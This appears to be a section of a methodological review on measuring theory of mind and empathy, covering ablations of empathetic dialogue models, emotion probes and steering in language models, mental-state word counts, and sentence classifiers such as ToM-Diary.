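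To test whether inferring beliefs and desires made the difference, researchers need an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Park and colleagues removed steps 1 to 4 together, so their result doesn't show the effect of steps 2 and 3 alone. They also scored the replies only by their similarity to the human counsellor's. On BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, removing the four steps lowered the GPT-4o version's score from 0.554 to 0.548, while plain GPT-4o scored 0.543. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku version, removing the same steps lowered the score from 0.538 to 0.527, but removing the modules that propose and check questions lowered it further, to 0.521.

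Empathy-R1 has the strongest evidence from human judges. Yao and colleagues asked 20 members of the public to rank six systems' anonymous replies to a sample of 100 posts. On posts from the researchers' own dataset, Empathy-R1's reply ranked first 44.3% of the time, against 16.3% for the runner-up, which was the model Empathy-R1 was built on, before its additional training. The paper's conclusion calls this lead nearly fourfold, but the ratio is 2.7. On an older dataset the lead was smaller, at 37.5% against 28.0% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1.

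These rankings compare a trained model with untrained or differently trained ones. For the version trained without the four layers, Yao and colleagues report only automatic scores:

| Measure | Untrained model | Trained without layers | Trained with layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 (words shared with human answers) | 0.253 | 0.296 | 0.314 |
| METEOR (similar, with looser matching) | 0.298 | 0.309 | 0.314 |
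| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.045 |

On the first two measures, training without the layers produced about 70% of the improvement. On the third, the untrained model did best. Yao and colleagues argue that a low ROUGE-L score reflects original phrasing. That may be true, but then it is unclear why a high BLEU-1 score should be evidence for the layers. None of these measures shows whether a reply reflects an understanding of the person.

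PEER didn't train a version without the three steps. The nearest comparison is a prompt that asks four models not trained on the steps to write them before replying. Two other language models graded the resulting conversations for empathy out of 100. In a separate test, SAGE, a language model plays the distressed user and reports an emotion score as the conversation proceeds.

| Untrained model | Empathy, plain prompt | Empathy, three steps | SAGE, plain prompt | SAGE, three steps |
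| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.2 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 68.4 |

With the three steps, empathy ratings fell for three of the four models, including Qwen3-VL, the model on which PEER was built. Simulated users ended up less happy with Qwen3-VL but happier with the other three. All four models gained 5 to 10 points for fluency and 18 to 36 for sounding human.

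Writing the three steps was not enough for PEER to produce good replies. After learning to imitate examples that included the steps, the model scored only 26.0 on SAGE, down from 72.5 before training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 73.5, and an adjustment that discouraged repetitive replies raised it to 85.1. The human evaluation doesn't show whether the steps helped, because PEER's competitors also used the three-step prompt.

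### Longer reasoning and extra training

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates the effect of training from that of reasoning. It describes training a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in conversations with SAGE's simulated users. The model scored 13.3 out of 100 before training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 61.7 without a thinking step and to 79.2 with one. A second training algorithm raised it to 68.3 without thinking and to 72.0 with it. Most of the improvement came from training, and thinking added between 4 and 18 points.

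This comparison is also flawed because the version without thinking was told to be brief and casual, which may have affected its score. In the thinking step, the model was asked for a reply strategy but didn't have to infer what the user believed, so the step might help simply by giving the model room to plan.

Extra training data can also look like a benefit of inferring the user's state. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, trained a model to write notes on the user's context, cognition (how they interpret the situation) and emotion, and then a support plan. The share of simulated conversations that ended successfully rose from 17.7% to 32.3%. But the version with notes was trained on 42,222 examples and the version without them on 10,679, because four larger models had each written notes for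 the same conversations.

Using notes from only one larger model presumably kept the number of examples about equal. The smaller model still matched the human supporter's choice of strategies 27% to 28% of the time, compared with 24% without notes and 30% with all four sets. So the notes probably help with choosing a strategy, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often conversations succeeded with notes from a single model.

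*CARE* (2025), which introduced the same four kinds of note, comes closest to testing belief inference separately. Removing all four lowered strategy-choice accuracy from 30.3% to 26.3%. Removing only the cognition notes or only the emotion notes lowered it modestly. Either kind may partly make up for the other's absence, since a note that someone is ashamed hints at what they believe.

Length alone probably doesn't explain everything. When Yao and colleagues switched on the untrained model's built-in reasoning, its replies ranked first less often, falling from 16.3% of the time to 11.4%. Still, a better control would have the model write equally long notes about something else, such as the order of events in the message.

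Researchers could also edit the notes. If they replaced "she thought he had remembered" with "she stopped expecting him to years ago" and left the message unchanged, a reply that depended on the belief should change. The reply might stay the same, because a model can write one thing in its notes and act on another. PEER reports cases in which the reasoning called for comfort but the reply offered practical advice.

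Judges in such experiments shouldn't see the model's notes unless users will, because visible notes can raise perceived empathy even if they don't improve the reply. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who saw a chatbot display emotionally supportive "thinking" gave it an average empathy score of 55.6, compared with 45.8 from those who saw no thinking.

### Inference that is not written out

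A model may also represent a user's emotion internally without mentioning it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict an emotion label from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the emotion.

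Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used this method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about three billion parameters. They took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions: afraid, angry, anxious, devastated, lonely, sad, terrified, furious, grateful and hopeful. They trained probes on 80% of the descriptions and tested them on the rest. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, identified the emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

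But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. A probe on the model's initial representation of each word, before any layer had combined words in context, reached 54.5%. So the words alone account for most of the original probe's success, and the model's processing adds about nine percentage points.

The margin matters because many of the descriptions name the feeling or come close. One person writes that they were scared when they saw a mountain lion, and another that they are thankful for their mother. Labelling these as afraid and grateful takes no theory of mind. Hidden states helped more with some distinctions than others. They separated devastated from sad 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for word counts, but did slightly worse than word counts at separating afraid from terrified. Even a perfect probe for emotion categories wouldn't show that the model had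 inferred the belief behind the emotion, such as the woman's belief that her father had remembered.

### Representing a state and using it

Bollepally and colleagues then had the model reply to 200 new messages and asked how much of the user's emotion carried over. For each emotion, they averaged the layer-11 hidden states of its 400 descriptions and subtracted the average for all ten emotions. The result is a direction that distinguishes, say, furious from the rest:

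direction for an emotion = average state for that emotion − average state for all emotions

Cosine similarity measured how closely a text's hidden state pointed in the direction for the user's emotion, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This alignment averaged 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, and it fell from message to reply in 77% of the pairs. The drop was largest for furious (0.269) and angry (0.229). Alignment barely changed for hopeful and rose slightly for grateful.

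The reply's score comes from feeding its text back into the model on its own, so it reflects which emotion the wording resembles. It doesn't show whether the model drew on the user's emotion when writing the reply, so a lower score doesn't establish that empathy was lost between understanding and response. For example, one message in the dataset comes from someone whose uncle hit their cat with his car and kept it secret for two weeks. The reply "How dare he! I'd be screaming" might align well with anger, while "Two weeks of not knowing, while he did" might not, even though it could show more understanding.

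Copying the user's emotion, as the 2020 system did, is a questionable goal when the user is furious or terrified. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge that a calmer reply may be appropriate, but also that training may have given the model a general preference for positive language. Their prompt, which told the model to reply as a medical assistant in one or two sentences, could also have encouraged calm. These explanations can't be distinguished without human ratings of the replies.

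Some labels also go beyond what is in the messages. "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labeled furious, and "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday" is labeled grateful, presumably because of what happened next. Even before any reply, the closest of the ten directions matched the label for only half of the messages.

A more basic limit of any probe is that the information it finds may have no effect on the reply, because researchers train the probe and the model doesn't use it. Bollepally and colleagues found that words aligned with the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per word as the rest of the message. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier words as it writes the next one, but they note that a large weight doesn't establish an effect on the output either.

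Steering is a more direct test. As *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers can take a direction that separates two emotions, add it to the hidden states while the model writes, and see whether the output shifts towards one of them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) did this with nine small models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found measurable shifts towards the target emotion in all of them. This makes it more plausible that emotion directions matter in a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to work out what a user needs.

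The best evidence from a larger model comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then derived a direction for each emotion from the model's hidden states. The directions also activated on text that described an emotional situation without naming the feeling, such as forgetting a mother's birthday.

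In another test, the researchers varied only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion directions responded to the change. Counting words would barely distinguish these messages, so this is better evidence than the Llama study that a model represents what a situation means.

Steering also changed which activities Claude favoured when asked to choose between them. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude processed the description of an activity made it favour that activity more, and adding "hostile" made it favour the activity less. But these experiments concern the model's own choices. The directions also don't continuously track any one person's emotional state, although the model can recover it by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

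Just before Claude replied, the "loving" direction was active in all twelve emotional scenarios, including one in which a colleague had taken credit for the user's work and the user wanted to scream. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with a tendency to respond empathetically. If so, Claude can represent a user's anger while preparing a reply in a different tone, and even a model that understood the user well would probably show a fall in alignment like Llama's. To show that Claude uses its representation of the user's feelings, researchers would have to alter only that representation and check whether the reply changes to suit the altered feeling.

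## Counting the words and grammar of mental states

The researchers who steered Claude's emotion directions could look inside the model, but someone studying a person's emails, or a chatbot whose maker keeps its workings private, has only the text. The easiest way to look for theory of mind in text is to count mental-state terms, which are words that name a thought, desire, intention or feeling, such as "believe" or "want". A program can do this for a million emails. The rationale is that people who think more about other minds should mention them more.

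Studies of children give this idea some support. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* (El Mouslih, Hodgins and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 experimental studies and two position papers. In one study, preschoolers who used more words about thinking while telling the story of a wordless picture book did better on theory-of-mind tests, even after the researchers accounted for age and verbal ability. The review concludes that the number of mental-state terms in spontaneous speech appears to be a strong proxy for theory of mind, which seems too optimistic for adults.

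### Scoring two replies by hand

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of words, and include every form of each ("think", "thinks", "thought").
2. Count the matches in the text.
3. Divide by the total number of words, since a longer text will contain more of almost any word.
4. Read each match and note whose mind it refers to, the writer's or someone else's.

Suppose the list contains "think", "know", "believe", "feel", "want", "hope", "remember" and "forget". One friend answers the message about the drill with condolences: "I think that's really awful, you know. I feel so bad for you, and I don't know what to say." The other offers a guess: "So when you saw his name come up, you thought he'd remembered. And then he only asked about the drill."

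| | Condolence | Guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total words | 20 | 20 |
| Matches | think, know, feel, know | thought, remembered |
| Overall rate | 20% | 10% |
| Matches about someone else's mind | 0 | 2 |
| Rate for other minds | 0% | 10% |

The condolence has twice the guess's overall rate of mental-state talk, but three of its four matches are about the friend's own mind, and the fourth, "you know", is a filler that doesn't really attribute knowledge to anyone. In the guess, "thought" attributes a belief to the woman, and "remembered" is what she believed about her father. A program can approximate step 4 by finding each verb's subject and separating "I" from "you", "he" and "she". It would still count "you know" as describing the woman's mind, which would give the condolence a rate of 5% for other minds.

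Ignoring whose mind the words refer to is especially risky in conversations with AI systems. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play users chatting with AI assistants, and labelled each message for whether its sender attributed a mind to themselves and whether they attributed one to the other party. The simulated users referred to their own minds in nearly every message, so a count that ignored whose mind was meant would mostly measure those references. Assistants instructed to put the user's comfort first and go along with them attributed more mental states to themselves, but the instructions barely changed how often users attributed a mind to the assistant. Someone counting mental-state terms across the whole conversation might have seen an increase and wrongly attributed it to the users.

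### Which words to count

Many researchers use the word lists in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the share of a text's words that falls into each of many categories. Its "insight" category covers words relating to "know", "how", "think" and "feel". *A case–control study examining the relationship between social cognition and post-traumatic stress* (Wiseman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used this category to compare 98 people who had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with 99 who didn't. Participants watched 90 seconds of a romantic comedy without sound, then described the scene in seven to ten lines. The researchers used the share of insight words as a measure of mentalizing.

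The PTSD group used more insight words, not fewer as Wiseman and colleagues had expected. Each standard-deviation increase in the share of insight words was associated with 1.65 times the odds of being in the PTSD group, after adjustment for age, gender, autism and verbal IQ. Yet scores on the study's multiple-choice tests of reading mental states, which have right answers, showed no significant association with PTSD. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the extra words could reflect hypermentalizing, or excessive and possibly inaccurate inference about other minds.

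The association may also be weaker than it looks. More than half of the PTSD group came from specialist clinics, while all the controls came from an online recruitment platform. Among the online participants alone, the odds ratio was 1.52 and no longer statistically significant. The category is also a problem because it includes "how", which doesn't name a mental state, and counts "think" in sentences like "I think they're on a date", where it only shows that the writer is unsure what they saw.

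Lists that specialists compile specifically for mental states avoid some of these problems. *Variation and Uniformity in Mental State Talk Across Three Languages* (Smith, 2024) compared a narrow list with a broad one on the same transcripts. The narrow list has eight verbs common in children's speech: "think", "know", "believe", "remember", "forget", "mean", "pretend" and "dream". For the broad list, native speakers of English, Mandarin and Moroccan Arabic went through every distinct word in their language's transcripts and marked those that could refer to a mental state. A program found the words in context, and the coders removed errors. Both counts included only references to other people's minds. The average participant used about 3 words from the narrow list and 36 from the broad one.

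The choice of word list can change whether groups appear to talk about minds equally often. With the eight verbs, speakers in the three countries had similar numbers of matches but different rates per word. With the broad list, the numbers differed but the rates were similar.

Any list also has to treat each word as either mental or not, but many verbs fall in between. To "stare" is physical but suggests interest, and to "refuse" is an action that implies an intention. For *Development and validation of the Mental-Physical Verb Norms (MPVN)*, Orr and Gilead (2023) asked participants to rate how far common verbs describe mental rather than physical activity. The ratings cover most of the verbs in a typical English text.

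To validate the norms, Orr and Gilead first compared the ratings with expert-compiled dictionaries of mental states and with existing ratings of how concrete verbs are. They then applied the ratings to texts from experiments and from a real online setting. Finally, they used a classification analysis to test whether the ratings add anything to other measures, and report that they do.

One can score a text with such norms by averaging the ratings of its verbs. Suppose, using invented ratings on a scale from 1 (physical) to 7 (mental), that "think", "know", "feel" and "remember" score 6, "see" scores 4, "say" and "ask" score 3, and "come up" scores 1. Each of the two replies has five verbs, not counting "is" and "do". The condolence averages 5.4 and the guess 4.0, so graded ratings still rank the two replies in the wrong order. Orr and Gilead designed the norms to capture mental descriptions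 of both self and others, so measuring inferences about others still requires separating the two.

Researchers can also turn ratings back into a list. *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* used a different set of norms, by Muraki and Pexman, in which people rated from 1 to 7 how closely a verb relates to thinking and understanding. The paper's "mental" verbs all scored above 5, and its comparison verbs scored 3.5 or less. Leaving out the verbs in between works well when choosing materials for an experiment, but someone scoring a letter also has to score any in-between verbs the writer used.

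### What word counts miss

Ordinary phrases cause many false matches. "I think it's raining" is about the weather, and "I think" shows that the speaker isn't certain. "Mean" is on the list of eight verbs, but in "that was mean of him" it's an adjective. A human reader can discard such cases, as Smith's coders did, but a program that matches spellings will count them.

Negation is harder because counting all negated verbs and discarding them all both give wrong results. "He didn't know what day it was" attributes ignorance to the father, which is one of the more useful inferences a friend could offer. "I don't know what he wanted" contains two mental-state terms, one of them about the father, but the writer declines to infer what he wanted.

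Counting also misses inferences that the writer expresses without mental-state terms. "His name on your phone, on your birthday. And then: the drill" scores zero on most lists, though it conveys both hope and disappointment. The sentence "I haven't told anyone this" also contains no mental-state term, but in Yan and colleagues' coding scheme, a user who says it to an assistant is treating the assistant as having a mind, since one can only confide in someone who understands. Yan and colleagues tested word lists for this purpose and found them too coarse.

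Readers routinely infer mental states from events. Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, scanned the brains of 43 people during stories, silent films and a factual text. In regions associated with theory of mind, activity rose and fell together across participants when the material was rich in mental states, whether or not it contained language. The factual text synchronized activity only weakly. A writer who describes what people did and lets readers infer why may have thought hard about those people's minds, but counting mental-state words will not detect this.

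A low count may also reflect the relationship more than the writer's ability. McClung and Reicher (2017) propose that how much mental-state language adults use depends on whether they see the other person as a member of their own group. To examine this, they had pairs from the same group or different groups chat and then describe each other in writing. If they are right, the same person could score higher when writing about a friend than when writing about a rival.

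Even a perfect count would not distinguish true attributions from false ones. "You thought he'd remembered" gets the same score whether the woman it addresses had hoped for a birthday call or had stopped expecting one years ago. To tell these cases apart, coders have to label whole sentences by whether the perspective-taking succeeded.

### Clauses that can contain a false belief

Grammar is a more specific sign. In "she thinks that he remembered", the object of "thinks" is the clause "he remembered", which linguists call a complement. The sentence can be true even if the complement is false, so this form is well suited to describing a mistaken belief. The right answer to the Sally-Anne test, written in full, is "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", which has the same form.

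False complements are better evidence of theory of mind than true ones, for the same reason that the Sally-Anne test uses a false belief. Someone who writes "she knows that he forgot" may only be reporting that he forgot, but writing "she thought that he had remembered" while knowing that he hadn't requires keeping her belief separate from the facts. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, can find complements automatically, but finding the false ones requires knowing what happened.

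Searching for "that" is not enough to find clauses that report what someone thinks or knows. English speakers often leave the word out, as in "you thought he'd remembered", and they also use it to introduce clauses that have nothing to do with anyone's mind. Whalen et al. (2016) contrast "The rat that the cat chased is grey" with "The rat knew that the cat was after it". Both contain an embedded clause, but only the sentence with "knew" embeds a perspective.

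The link between language and false-belief understanding in children is well established. El Mouslih and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 104 studies with nearly 9,000 children, in which language ability explained 18% of the variation in false-belief scores, and 10% after accounting for age. General grammar explained 29% of the variation, word meaning 23%, and memory for complements, which is the ability to recall what someone wrongly said or thought, 44%. The last figure may be higher partly because recalling this already involves much of what a false-belief test requires.

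There is also evidence that complements help children understand false beliefs. In a study that followed three- to five-year-olds for a year, mastery of complements predicted later success on false-belief tests, but not vice versa. In another experiment, training three-year-olds on sentences with embedded clauses was enough to improve their false-belief reasoning. Similar training helped autistic children, and the improvement lasted at least four to six weeks.

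All this concerns how children acquire the ability. An adult who uses more complements isn't necessarily better at understanding people, because nearly every adult has mastered the construction and may use it more in a legal brief than in a love letter. The review's closest evidence on adults comes from Mandarin speakers with and without schizophrenia. Those who produced more embedded clauses in spontaneous speech did better on two theory-of-mind tasks. But a critic objected that the researchers had counted some constructions, including one that moves the object in front of the verb, without showing that they were embedded clauses. The correlation might therefore reflect something other than talk about minds.

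Complements are not necessary for expressing a thought either. A novelist can write "Was she angry with him?" and leave readers to understand that the character is wondering. *Theory of Mind in Freely-Told Children's Narratives* (van Dijk, Spruit and van Duijn, 2023) gives this example to show that a sentence about someone's thoughts can be grammatically simple.

### Classifying stories by the minds of their characters

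Van Dijk and colleagues combined words and grammar in one classifier. They collected 442 stories from as many Dutch children aged 4 to 12, who made them up and told them to their classmates. Experts labelled each story by the mental depth of its deepest character:

- **Actor:** a character with no evident inner life. In one story, a princess sits on a throne and has a unicorn.
- **Agent:** a character who pursues goals, perceives things or reacts with emotion, without explicit thoughts. A prince sees a villain and calls the police.
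- **Person:** a character with explicit desires, beliefs or intentions. A girl really wants to play outside, her mother forbids it, and she goes anyway.

Two experts first labelled the same 8% of the stories and reached a kappa of 0.62. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled another 8% and reached 0.84. One of them labelled the rest alone.

The classifier used 205 features of each story. Six were measures that earlier research had linked to theory of mind:

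- how uncommon the story's words are
- how varied its vocabulary is
- how far apart grammatically linked words are
- how many complements it has per utterance
- how often it uses words such as "this", "there" and "the", which depend on what listeners can see or already know
- how many social words it contains, such as "mother" or "invite"

The other 199 features recorded whether particular common words appeared at all. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the stories and tested it on the remaining 20%. They summarized its performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

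F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Deepest character | Stories in full set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | 52 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Agent | 201 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Person | 189 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Macro F1, the average score across the three categories, was 0.71. It is stricter than accuracy because it gives the rare Actor category as much weight as the others. The test set contained only about ten Actor stories, and the classifier missed half of them. When van Dijk and colleagues repeated the process with 100 different divisions of the stories, macro F1 averaged 0.69 and the score for Actor stories fell to 0.52. El Mouslih and colleagues point out that nobody tested the classifier on an independent dataset, so its performance on other children's stories, and even more so on adults' letters, is unknown.

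Complements, "want", "think" and a richer vocabulary all made the Person label more likely. This fits the research on false belief, but the result partly reflects how the experts labelled the stories. They gave the Person label to stories in which characters explicitly want or think something, so a classifier that detects "want" and "think" is detecting some of the words the experts relied on.

Story length could also have helped predict the labels. A longer story is more likely to include a character who wants something, and one such character is enough for the Person label. It is also more likely to contain each of the 199 words. Half of the stories had 87 words or fewer, but some were much longer. Van Dijk and colleagues don't report how well length alone would have predicted the labels.

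Each label describes the theory of mind shown in one story, rather than the child's ability. A child who tells a story about a princess on a throne may understand other minds perfectly well and simply prefer that kind of story. Another child may borrow a plot with complex characters from a book. Most text measures are likewise better described as measuring the theory of mind shown in a text than the writer's ability.

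### The problem of text length

Smith's study is the most direct test of whether adults who talk more about minds are also better at reading them. In it, 177 adults in the United States, China and Morocco described aloud nine short videos of social situations. They then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which asks people to choose which of four words fits each of 36 photographs of eyes. The average score was about 22 out of 36.

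Participants who used more mental-state terms did score higher, but so did those who simply talked more, and the two went together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93. With the broad list, the model that best predicted test scores was:

predicted score = constant + 0.0074 × total words + 0.082 × mental-state terms − 0.000067 × total words × mental-state terms

This model explained 36% of the variation in scores. The coefficient of 0.082 seems to mean that each additional mental-state term adds 0.082 points, but because of the final part of the equation, that would be true only for someone who had said nothing. For real participants, the benefit shrinks as they talk more:

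| Total words spoken | Predicted change from ten more mental-state terms |
| --- | --- |
| 395 (a quarter of participants spoke less) | +0.6 points |
| 790 (the median) | +0.3 points |
| 1,261 (a quarter spoke more) | about 0 |

Each additional mental-state term raises the predicted score more than each additional word does, but people differ by hundreds of words and only by dozens of mental-state terms. Going from 395 to 1,261 words, with mental-state terms at their median of 31, raises the predicted score by about 4.6 points. Going from 15 to 55 mental-state terms, with total words at their median, raises it by about 1.2 points. Both ranges cover the middle half of participants. On this comparison, talkativeness is a much stronger predictor, although Smith calls it slightly stronger. But total words and mental-state terms have a correlation of 0.93, so few participants talked a lot while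 rarely mentioning minds, and estimates of their separate effects are uncertain.

The narrow list of eight verbs gave almost the same result, explaining 35% of the variation. Smith thinks verbs of belief may carry most of the useful information. But both models also included total word count, so the results could also be similar because length accounted for most of what each model explained.

The reason talkative people did better is unclear. Smith suggests that people who read others easily may feel more comfortable with a stranger and so talk more, or that people with larger vocabularies both talk more and know more of the test's answer words. The vocabulary explanation would mean that neither the word count nor the test score mainly measures theory of mind. Even if that explanation is wrong, this test, like others that use pictures, is an uncertain standard.

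Dividing by total words, as in step 3 of the procedure, is the usual remedy, but it works poorly for short texts. In a 20-word reply, one more match raises the rate by five percentage points. Smith found that rates varied most among the participants who said least, and therefore used counts and entered total words separately.

To control for length, a researcher should first test how well total word count alone predicts the outcome, then add the count of mental-state terms and check whether the prediction improves on new data. A simpler alternative is to compare only texts of similar length. If each writer has produced many short messages, pooling them gives a steadier rate of mental-state terms. The same precautions apply when people do the scoring. McKemey's *Comparing the Utility of Scoring Methods for the Hinting Task* found that participants who said less got lower scores under revised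 scoring rules for a theory-of-mind test, and it recommends controlling for verbosity.

Comparisons also need to control for topic. In Smith's analysis of the broad list, the video being described, together with how its effect varied by country, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation that the model attributed to videos, participants and countries. A video about sickness drew more mental-state talk than average, and one about someone breaking a social norm drew much less. Comparing one person's condolence letters with another's complaints to the council would mostly measure the difference in topic.

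## Classifying sentences by how far the writer takes another's perspective

People who read whole sentences can notice inferences that a word count misses, so researchers can have people label sentences and train a classifier on the labels.

In 2021 psychologists at Seoul National University classified sentences by how far the writer takes another's perspective, using a dataset called ToM-Diary. It contains 74,014 sentences from 18,238 short Korean diaries, which paid contributors wrote between October 2020 and April 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers they trained are now outdated, but anyone who labels sentences today faces the same choices the researchers did.

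### The four levels

| Level | What the writer does | Example | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Mentions nobody else | "I went to the mall" | 32.3% |
| 1 | Mentions someone without inferring their mental state | "I saw a man walking down the street" | 59.1% |
| 2 | Fails or refuses to take their perspective | "I don't understand why they refuse to wear masks" | 4.5% |
| 3 | Takes their perspective | "It must have been hard for them to continue working" | 4.1% |

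Level 3 writers are supposed to separate their own thoughts from the other person's and consider possible reasons for what that person did. Level 2 is for writers who jump to conclusions or criticize blindly.

The top two levels, 2 and 3, don't fit a scale of increasing theory of mind, because they differ partly in how charitable the writer is. "He only rang because he wanted his drill back" attributes a desire to the father and uses it to explain the call. This explanation may well be correct, but an annotator could call it jumping to a conclusion and choose level 2. "It must have been hard for him to ring" would probably get level 3, even if he found it easy.

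Some sentences needed special rules:

- **Governments and other organizations** count as other people only if the writer specifies their intentions. "The government extended the current social distancing level for another two weeks" doesn't.
- **Reported opinions** get level 1 when the writer may simply have heard them. "They think there is relatively low risk of infection when exercising outdoors" is an example.
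- **Fictional characters** don't count, because a novel often states what its characters think.

Word counts would credit the writer for "think" even if "they" had stated the opinion outright. The second rule corrects this, but it also gives no credit to a writer who did infer the opinion.

### How much the annotators agreed

Six graduate-level psychology experts wrote the guideline. As practice, three of them labelled the same 300 sentences and agreed on more than 70%. The team then revised the guideline, chose 30 annotators who had studied or were studying psychology, and trained them in an online workshop. A reviewer approved each labelled diary or returned it with comments. The reviewers met weekly to settle ambiguous sentences by majority vote.

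That is a careful procedure, but the 70% is the only agreement figure the researchers give, and raw agreement is flattering. If two people each used the four labels as often as they occur in the dataset, they would agree by chance on this share of sentences:

0.323² + 0.591² + 0.045² + 0.041² = 0.457

kappa = (0.70 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.45

The two experts who labelled the Dutch children's stories reached agreement of 0.84 on their second attempt. The comparison may be unfair to ToM-Diary, because its kappa depends on assumptions. If the practice sentences were spread equally over the four levels, chance agreement would be 0.25 and kappa 0.60. If "70%" means that all three experts chose the same label, pairs of them could have agreed on as many as 80% of sentences, which would give a kappa of 0.63 using the dataset's share of sentences at each level. The 70% figure also describes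 the experts before they revised the guideline, not the 30 annotators who used it afterwards.

No version of this calculation measures how well people agreed on level 3 alone. Levels 0 and 1 make up over 90% of the dataset, so people could agree well overall and still disagree about most of the sentences of most interest.

### Four classifiers

For their main experiment, the researchers took the same number of sentences from each level, 3,031, and matched the levels for sentence length. The matching was a good precaution, since sentences at levels 2 and 3 tend to be longer and a classifier could otherwise have used length as a clue. They trained four classifiers on 9,700 of these sentences and tested them on 1,212, with 303 from each level:

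- **Naive Bayes** ignores word order beyond adjacent pairs and calculates which level the words are most typical of.
- **A feed-forward network** is a simple neural network.
- **A BiLSTM** is a neural network that processes the sentence word by word in both directions.
- **BERT** is a language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text before the researchers trained it on the diaries.

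The table gives the share of each level's test sentences that each classifier labelled correctly. The researchers call this accuracy, but for a single level it is the same as recall.

| Classifier | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| BiLSTM | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
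| BERT | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT scored highest overall, at 0.78, mainly because it was much better at recognizing level 1. At level 3 it was no better than the BiLSTM, and the two differed by about three sentences.

Naive Bayes did best at level 2, which suggests that failed perspective-taking has a recognizable vocabulary, perhaps phrases such as "don't understand". Level 3 seems to depend more on grammar. When the researchers gave the BiLSTM only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, its score at level 3 fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Korean often marks a guess such as "it must have been hard" with a verb ending, so dropping the grammatical elements may have removed the sign that the writer was guessing.

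The researchers also wrote 80 new sentences, half typical of their level and half similar to those that annotators and reviewers often disagreed about. BERT labelled all the typical ones correctly. Judging by the scores, each level had ten difficult sentences. BERT got seven right at level 0, six at level 1 and five at each of levels 2 and 3, for a total of 23 out of 40, the same as naive Bayes.

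Forty sentences are too few to rank classifiers, and their correct labels were deliberately debatable. Still, BERT lost its advantage over a word-based method on the sentences that require judgement to label. It may have scored high on the typical sentences largely because of their typical phrasing.

### From a balanced test to ordinary diaries

Level 3 made up a quarter of the test sentences but only 4.1% of the dataset. Estimating how BERT would do at the lower rate requires knowing how often it mistakes each of the other levels for level 3. The researchers don't report this, so the following calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong labels. For example, BERT mislabelled 24% of level 1 sentences, so 8% of all level 1 sentences would be labelled level 3.

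| True level | Sentences per 10,000 | Share labelled level 3 | Number labelled level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,226 | 3.7% | 118 |
| 1 | 5,914 | 8.0% | 473 |
| 2 | 451 | 8.3% | 38 |
| 3 | 410 | 72.0% | 295 |

BERT would label 924 sentences as level 3, and 295 of those labels would be correct, a precision of about 32%. The same assumption gives 78% on the balanced test set. The estimate is sensitive to the share of level 1 sentences that BERT labels as level 3. If that share were 4%, precision would be 43%, and if it were 12%, precision would be 25%.

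This matters when comparing writers. Someone who writes constantly about other people without ever considering their thoughts would have 8% of their sentences labelled level 3, close to the 9.2% for the whole dataset. A writer who really took others' perspectives twice as often as average, with the other levels in their usual proportions, would have 11.9% labelled level 3, which is less than a third higher than the dataset's figure.

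The researchers also trained the classifiers on 71,590 sentences, with the levels in roughly their original proportions, and tested them on the same balanced set. Naive Bayes put nearly every sentence in level 1, recognizing 99% of the sentences at that level and none from levels 2 or 3. BERT improved to 0.94 at level 0 and 0.87 at level 1, but fell to 0.62 at both levels 2 and 3.

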